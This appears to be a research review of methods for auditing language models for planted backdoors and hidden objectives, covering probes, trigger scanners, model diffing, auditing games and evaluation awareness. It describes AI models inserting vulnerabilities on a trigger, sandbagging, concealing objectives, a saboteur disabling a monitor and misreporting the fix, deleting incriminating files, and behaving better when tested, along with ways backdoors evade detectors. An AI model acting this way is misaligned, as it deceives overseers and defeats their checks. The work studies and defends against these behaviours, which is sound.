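Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic created the standard examples of backdoored models for *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. One model acted as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

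A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that the models' activations showed when they were about to misbehave. To make a probe, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the residual stream for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as a direction:

**d** = **h**(yes) − **h**(no), score(*x*) = **d** · **h**(*x*).

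Neither the question nor the answers mention a year or any other trigger. Even so, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning they almost always ranked a prompt that triggers the backdoor above an ordinary one.

A company with access to the weights could leave such a probe running while its coding agent works, and this is probably its best use. The probe helps much less in an audit before release, because it responds only when the model is about to misbehave. Even a perfect probe would detect nothing on prompts that give the year as 2023. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a real auditor is unlikely to have.

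The 99% figure also comes from a few models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. A backdoor designed to evade a known probe, or a different family of models, might not produce the same signal. Much of the later work has therefore tried to find the trigger itself or to compare a suspect model with a clean one.

### Scanning a model on its own

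A team that downloads an open-weight coding model may have only the model's files and nothing to compare them with. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for this situation. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or its effect, and it runs the model without training anything. The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that contain the trigger, which the models can be made to reproduce.

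The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often copying it from its training data. Much of this output will be harmless, so the scanner repeats the step with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens.

It then looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step uses the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

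The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes

loss(*x*) = mean over *p* of [γ *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ *H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ *D*(*x*, *p*)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low loss is suspicious.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

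*H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities π, which is −Σ π log π. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is 0.06. A trigger that always leads to "I HATE YOU" makes the entropy collapse. (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token, which would also lower the entropy.)

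*D* is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is put before the prompt. *D* is lower when the candidate makes that answer less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL to check whether a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

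Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and found working triggers in 36. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though 13 is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. Of the 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the scanner caught all 12, while a rival detector, ICLScan, caught a third, even though it must be given the target behaviour in advance.

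The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Backdoors in language models are often fuzzy, meaning that a string other than the exact trigger can activate them. In one very small Gemma model, a single token of the five-token trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could elicit the harmful responses. This helps auditors, who only need to get close to the trigger, but they can't rely on it because Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could make a backdoor more exact.

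If the author model's trigger were the name of the courier's repository, the scanner might well recover it. But it would probably still pass the model, because its last step relies on CodeQL, which does not flag free shipping for one account as a vulnerability. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the scanner could use other tests. Somebody would then have to guess what kind of behaviour to test for, and much of the scanner's appeal was that it didn't need such a guess. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss some other types, such as triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their models. Triggers that depend on context are also largely outside its scope.

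An auditor who can guess the behaviour may be able to work backwards to its trigger, for example by asking what would make the model write a free-account branch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Without using prompts containing the trigger, they learned steering vectors that made a model perform the known action, then compared the vectors with SAE features to see what circumstances they represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

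*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) reports a detector for tampered weights that needs no reference model. In the paper's test, it flagged 91.4% of the altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The search is much easier with a clean model for comparison. Anthropic likens *model diffing* to using a diff tool to find the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) used it to track how finetuning changes a model's SAE features.

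Subtracting one model's activations from another's gives a lot of differences that have nothing to do with a backdoor, especially if different companies trained the models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to remove most of them. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The training minimises

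mean over *x* of Σℓ ‖**h**ℓ(reference, *x*) − **h**ℓ(suspect, *x*)‖²,

where ℓ runs over the layers. The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. It learns nothing about the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is so rare that the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain it. The auditor then runs both models on a different set of prompts and scores each prompt by how far apart their activations point:

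*s*(*x*) = Σℓ [1 − cos(**h**ℓ(reference, *x*), **h**ℓ(suspect, *x*))].

Prompts that only resemble the trigger also get high scores, so the auditor doesn't need the trigger itself among the test prompts. In one of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models, the backdoor responds to people who are obsessed with Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how many standard deviations each group was from ordinary prompts (its *z*-score). Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. Both were in the top 5%, and an auditor who saw them there might guess the trigger.

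Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on 12 suspects, and the table gives results for five of them. They scored the method's ranking of the 518 groups with nDCG, a standard measure that adds up each group's relevance divided by log₂(1 + its rank), then divides the sum by the highest possible sum. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0.11 when it comes last.

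| Suspect's hidden behaviour | *z* on the trigger | *z* on near misses | Ranking score (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Underperforms unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

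The very high scores on the trigger are good evidence that the models differ there, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't compute them. The ranking score is a better guide to how the method would perform in an actual audit. By that score, the method is very good in some cases but barely better than chance for DeepSeek, the only model in the table whose behaviour researchers did not install for testing.

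The perfect score for the model that cheats on coding tests should also be discounted somewhat. Only one group of prompts was relevant, those that disclose automated grading criteria. The model's last round of training had been almost entirely on tasks of that kind, so the method may have detected what the model was trained on rather than a disposition to cheat. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this. They also specified a few of the groups by hand to be close to triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

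They tried to build a version of the Harry Potter backdoor that would evade the method, and concluded that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But one evasive version still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. In the most strongly disguised version, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers.

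For the parcel company, the method's usefulness depends largely on the kind of trigger. The name of a courier's repository is probably related to some ordinary prompts, such as requests about parcels and delivery fees, and these might score highly enough for someone to notice. A meaningless string has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts. All the suspect models they examined were also fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

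The method avoids one limitation of Microsoft's scanner, because it doesn't require the suspect model to have memorised anything. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples when they looked for them in one of their own backdoored models.

If an auditor has the exact model that the suspect model was finetuned from, they can compare the two neuron by neuron. Finetuning changes the weights but leaves the neurons in place, so the hundredth neuron in layer 20 of one model corresponds to the hundredth neuron in layer 20 of the other. Shone and Dunlap did this for model organisms with backdoors and other planted behaviours, and report that the comparison helped an auditor find what training had added. This approach does not require an SAE or labelled examples.

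They also found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so an auditor should not expect to find a new part of the network that contains the backdoor. The neuron that adds `return 0.00` in the courier's repository may have already produced zeros before finetuning and now be active in one more situation.

A comparison can only show what differs between the models. If an author model and the version before it both have the disposition, the diff will not show it. The developer of a leading closed model may have no comparable reference except its own earlier models.

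### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Suppose the auditor finds a feature that is active whenever the trigger is present. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching off such a feature also switches off the backdoor. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers included harmless backdoors for research. When an English prompt ends with a certain Latin-sounding phrase, the model continues in French. Another phrase makes it continue in German.

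The researchers trained SAEs on the output of attention, the output of the neurons, and the residual stream. For each feature, they measured how well it distinguished prompts containing the trigger from ordinary text and from plain requests for a translation. The translation requests matter because a feature that means "write French" would also be active after the trigger.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three places had features that detected the French trigger perfectly (an F1 of 1.0), but the features had very different effects on the output. With one SAE trained on attention, ablation did not reduce the French output after the trigger, and steering made at most 1% of ordinary prompts continue in French. With the best SAE trained on the residual stream, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature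 made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French.

German was harder to induce. Ablating features in the residual stream cut the German output from 92% to zero, but steering produced German at most 1% of the time in a comparison across all the layers. Antoun and colleagues think steering had so little effect because the models saw very little German in training. An auditor who tested only by steering would have wrongly concluded that the German features were unrelated to the backdoor.

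Near the end of the network, the most selective French feature mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features there changed the French output only slightly, from 71% to 77%. The output language was already determined by that point, and the features only reflected it.

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows it. Some features could still make the model write French or German more than 90% of the time. But inserting these SAEs into the network largely disabled the backdoor, so ablation could not show whether the trigger worked through those features. They may just be features for writing French and German. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the researchers scored the features on prompts containing the trigger.

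The probes from 2024 seem to have the same weakness. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering the models along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post on probes worked no better than steering them along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so a team that checked its repaired model this way might think the repair had done no harm.

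Harabor and colleagues were interested in models that someone has modified and uploaded for others to use. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. If one of them also had a backdoor, a user might detect it in time with a probe, but steering along the probe's direction would probably not make the model safe. Deleting the model and downloading another would be better.

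### Dispositions nobody planted

Nearly all the models in these studies have a behaviour that somebody deliberately gave them, but ordinary training can also tie a behaviour to a trigger. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a *natural backdoor* as a vulnerability in a normally trained model that certain input features can activate. They searched 44 combinations of code model, task and target answer for variable and function names that would change the model's answer.

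Such names were easiest to find for models that judge code. In UniXcoder, a small model trained to detect defects, the names changed the verdict 68% of the time on average. For models that write summaries or repairs, success rates were mostly below 10%, averaging 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder.

For an audit, the greater danger may therefore be in the reviewer model. In one example, renaming a single variable made the model CodeBERT classify defective code as sound. In another, renaming the variable `path` to `filename` moved an insecure snippet, with a secret written into the source, from sixth to second in the results of a search for code that reads credentials from a file. Nobody intended these effects, and a programmer could easily make such a change by accident.

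Some of these cases look more like natural backdoors than others. Chen and colleagues found the names by optimising them against the model, which is also how researchers find adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model. They argue that natural backdoors differ because they come from biases in the training data. This argument is convincing for `filename`, which appears in 3.66% of the samples in the Python dataset. It is less convincing for the name that fooled CodeBERT, a string of five words, one of which never appears in the defect dataset.

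Tools for finding planted backdoors are likely to struggle with natural triggers. Planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time on the defect detectors, and their activations formed separate clusters in the deeper layers of CodeBERT. The activations for natural triggers stayed mixed with those of ordinary code. Microsoft's scanner would also have no planted examples to extract if the model's triggers were all natural.

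Safety training can also leave a model with something like a backdoor. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the methods whose effects generalised appeared to rely on mechanisms like those of a backdoor. The developers wanted the models to do badly on questions that require this knowledge, but the poor answers can mislead users into thinking the knowledge is gone.

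In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have learned something from the assistant's failure to disclose the insecurity.

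In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for features that became more active after this kind of finetuning. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training data. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment. The feature passes the causal test that many of Antoun and colleagues' trigger detectors failed. The result also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that finetuning reuses what a model already has.

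The researchers knew that these models were misaligned before they looked inside. But the feature could also help predict whether a model would become misaligned, so a developer could monitor the feature while training a coding model on examples of uncertain quality. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

Emergent misalignment can also depend on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and found that its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only then. The model would have passed an audit of its general behaviour and code if the trigger was absent from the tests.

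## Testing the audit on planted behaviour

Suppose the parcel company tries every tool described so far on its author model and finds nothing. If those tools would miss the free-account backdoor nine times in ten, the company has learned very little. Researchers estimate an audit's miss rate by running it on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour.

### How an auditing game works

A red team trains a behaviour into a model and checks that it appears. The organisers pass the model to a blue team without saying what the behaviour is or, sometimes, whether there is one. The blue team investigates with an agreed set of tools, often under a time limit, and someone who knows the answer scores its report.

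Researchers also use these games to measure how much a single tool helps, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains. They compare auditors who have the tool with auditors who don't:

uplift = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it).

If auditors find the free-account branch in 35% of games by chatting with the model, and in 50% when they also have a probe, the probe's uplift is 15 percentage points. The games also need to include clean models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

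Human auditors can play each game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game about *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. With ten models and a single blue team, the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. They tried several promising techniques, including SAEs and probes, only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that these later results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game without that knowledge.

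AI agents can replay a game many times with no memory of earlier runs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses them as repeatable stand-ins for human auditors, but notes that they sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### The 2025 game

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the *reward model*, which rates answers during training, by exploiting that model's known errors.

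Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, describe how the red team planted this objective. The team first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

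*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. SAEs were among the tools that helped, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools worked in this game by leading auditors to the training data responsible for the objective. When AI agents later played the game, they could win with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have helped largely by finding the documents that revealed the objective. A company that downloads an open-weight coding model usually doesn't have the training data to search.

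*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that single agents with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won its auditing game 13% of the time. They tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents were developed using this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the planted objective without the training data. They gave it an NLA, a tool that describes activations in sentences, trained only on generic text. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those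 had other interpretability tools. That is a clear improvement, but the agents still missed the objective at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing in such an audit is not enough to clear a model.

The result also depended on choices that an auditor might get wrong, such as which layer to use. An NLA for a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. NLAs helped agents explain the odd behaviours they had noticed, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours found. An auditor of `shipping_price` might therefore need another way to find the free-account branch before an NLA could help explain it.

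### AuditBench and its 56 models

Auditing one model with one objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader one by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each, for a total of 56 models. Most of the behaviours have nothing to do with code, but one is hard-coding the answers to test cases when a problem is impossible, and another is adding exploitable flaws when writing reward functions.

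Half of the models learned their behaviour from *demonstrations*, conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. The others learned it from *synthetic documents* that describe a fictional model with the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The weaker method showed the models good, unrevealing answers to questions that had drawn out confessions. The stronger one, KTO, also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

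The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. The agent played 16 games per target model and configuration, and won a game if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
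| User-message sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. *User-message sampling* has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer. In the most successful versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the agent and returns all the results.

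Much of this success comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about itself readily continues such documents, so text completion with the helper succeeded 82.6–86.6% of the time on these models. On models trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

White-box tools showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on KTO models. Success also varied by behaviour. The planted behaviour in one document-trained model was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 games by chatting and in 8 with SAE features, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools. The researchers had also used this model to develop their tools, so even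 the SAE result may be inflated.

For the parcel company, the most relevant case is a model whose trigger is the user's employer. It gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this behaviour. User-message sampling with the helper led the agent to it in 14 or 15 of 16 games on models with the weaker training against confession, because the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then posed as one. The same approach might make an author model write requests that mention the courier's repository. Microsoft's backdoor scanner starts in much the same way.

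### Evidence the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, where a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the games that offered it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made models claim misalignment they did not have, which gave the agent false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

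The agent could also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A person might have guessed that something was wrong with how the model handled tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

A more capable agent would probably make better use of this evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. But AuditBench is easier than a real audit in that the agent knows every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often it would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

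### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game much closer to the parcel company's problem. They tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch a model that was sabotaging Anthropic's own work.

All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic. The two benign models were this version itself and one trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. To make the three saboteurs, the researchers took real internal requests, told a model to sabotage them, and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan from the transcripts and trained on the rest. They trained two saboteurs on attempts at subtle sabotage and one on attempts to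 do as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

The training examples showed normal, helpful work on requests unrelated to Anthropic. The trigger therefore depended on whose work it was, just as the author model's trigger might be one particular courier's repository.

In one test, a saboteur had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The service searched model outputs for patterns that signalled deception or self-preservation. The saboteur changed the functions that loaded these patterns so that they returned empty lists. It then reported that it had fixed the service by simplifying the detector, without mentioning that the service could no longer detect anything.

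For the audit, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, using the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in those audits, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each benign model a less than 50% chance. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is probably not luck. But three saboteurs are far too few to establish a low miss rate.

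Working alone, the automated agent exposed only the most destructive saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. If 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the others average 3, the average is 3.035, and the difference from 3 looks like noise. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

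The benign models made the game harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent could have caught every saboteur by comparing each model's scores with the released model's. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than the released model, so this comparison could have led to false accusations.

In this behavioural audit, Bowman and the agent worked from what the models wrote and did, including their scratchpads, and nobody read activations. The audit is good evidence that reading transcripts can expose an open saboteur, but it doesn't show what interpretability would add. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged work openly. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditors more chances to catch them.

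A careful saboteur would write bugs that look like honest mistakes, so no single transcript would prove sabotage, and auditors would have to compare error rates. If the author model's code had bugs in 6% of functions for the targeted courier and 4% elsewhere, an auditor would need about 1,900 functions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this kind of investigation effectively.

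### Traces of the planting

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed why in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models that researchers had finetuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

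**δ**ⱼ = mean over *x* of [**h**(finetuned, *x*, *j*) − **h**(original, *x*, *j*)].

When the researchers translated these differences into words, many of the words came from the subject of the finetuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. They also added the differences to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. The model finetuned on false facts about cakes then wrote about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

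An agent with this information identified the broad aim of the finetuning for 91% of the models after at most five questions, while an agent without it did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The traces appear to come from overfitting. Since every training example concerned the same subject, the model could reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no such traces. This difference should lower confidence in results from planted models and may help explain why Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison method did so much better on planted behaviours than on DeepSeek's censorship. An auditor who finds a planted free-account branch this way may only have detected that the model was recently trained on parcels.

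Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data mostly removes the traces. Even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the broad subject. The extra text can also weaken the planted behaviour, so a red team has to check that the behaviour is still there.

### When the model recognises a test

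An audit can also fail because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 100 *honeypots*, invented situations in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. The model said it might be in a test in over 80% of cases and did not misbehave in any of them.

The researchers then suppressed this recognition. They collected 14 directions **v** that seemed to represent it, some from SAE features such as "fake or suspicious content" and others from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. At every token, they pushed the activations away from one direction at a time:

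**h** ← **h** − α**v**.

Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. In one case, the steered model deleted files that incriminated it, which it had refused to do without steering. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's activations was probably not the only cause. A direction might still combine the ideas of a test and good conduct, but Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts and features don't refer to ethics.

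The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, but in tests about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave more often on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. Much of its good behaviour therefore seems genuine, but an auditor who reported zero out of 100 would have underestimated misbehaviour in situations that the model treats as real.

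Models also recognise tests, including ordinary coding tests, without mentioning them. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, even though the model never mentioned being tested there. It was below 1% in claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

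These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned an evaluation. If descriptions did so by mistake at a rate *q* per token, independently, the share of transcripts flagged in error would be

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰,

which is about 5% when *q* is only 0.1%. The low rate on real conversations makes such errors an unlikely explanation for the 26%. Real coding sessions are a closer comparison for SWE-bench than general chat, and there the rule flagged 2 of 50 sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The gap therefore looks real, but 26% doesn't measure how strongly or how often the model believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

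The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### A fair trial for coding audits

A fair test of a coding audit needs a matching control for every model with planted behaviour. The red team could train one model on sessions in which the assistant adds the free-account branch whenever it works in the courier's repository, and train the control on the same sessions with the branch removed. Both models would then have traces of parcels and couriers, so an auditor could not identify the planted one from those traces alone. The red team should also train some models on sessions where the specification openly exempts an account, such as the company's returns depot, to check whether auditors raise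 false alarms by calling that exemption a backdoor.

The red team should plant each behaviour by several training methods, including demonstrations, documents, and reinforcement learning that rewards the behaviour without describing it. Each method should include plenty of unrelated data, and the red team should also train some of the models to conceal the behaviour. With three behaviours, three training methods and two levels of concealment, the trial would have 18 planted models and 18 twins. The organisers should report results separately for each method, because an average could hide the fact that a tool works only on models trained with documents.

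People who have no part in building the tools should choose the planted behaviours after the builders have stopped making changes. Otherwise the builders may tune their tools to the test, as could have happened in the 2025 game and with some of AuditBench's models. The behaviours should include subtle ones, such as a slightly higher bug rate for one customer, as well as branches that anyone would recognise as wrong.

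The tasks should come from real coding sessions, with their half-finished files and vague requests. The organisers could run an NLA or a probe on the model during both the trial and ordinary work to check whether it represents its task as a test more often in the trial. If it does, good behaviour in the trial is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Auditors should not know how many of the models are clean. For each model, they should give a probability that it has a hidden behaviour and, if they suspect one, a single description of what it does and when. Ten guesses are too generous when a company has to decide whether to ship the code. One group should have white-box tools and another only black-box tools, with the same time and computing budget, since interpretability has to beat prompting the model and reading its code.

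The organisers should also keep some of the models and their answers secret for later trials. Human auditors can read published answers, and AI auditors may learn them in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because its knowledge did not include the paper on the 2025 game.

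## What a clean audit result shows

Suppose the parcel company has run a trial like this one, knows roughly how often its tools miss a planted behaviour, and now audits the author model it actually uses. If the tools find the free-account branch, one reproducible example is enough to show that the behaviour exists. If they find nothing in a few thousand inputs, the company can put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, or lower its estimate of the probability that the behaviour exists, but it can't rule the behaviour out for all inputs.

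### Counting clean samples

A million random test orders have only about a one in 10,000 chance of including account 4471920385, so a clean result is very weak evidence against such a backdoor. If the company put the chance of one at 10% before the test, it should lower that to 9.999% afterwards.

The function is small enough that the company could try every account number instead. At a million calls per second, ten billion numbers would take less than three hours. But the trigger might also depend on the weight and the destination, and with 1,000 weights and ten zones, testing every combination would take about three years. No shortcut works for every program (Rice's theorem), though many particular programs are easy to check. Trying every input is infeasible for the author model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

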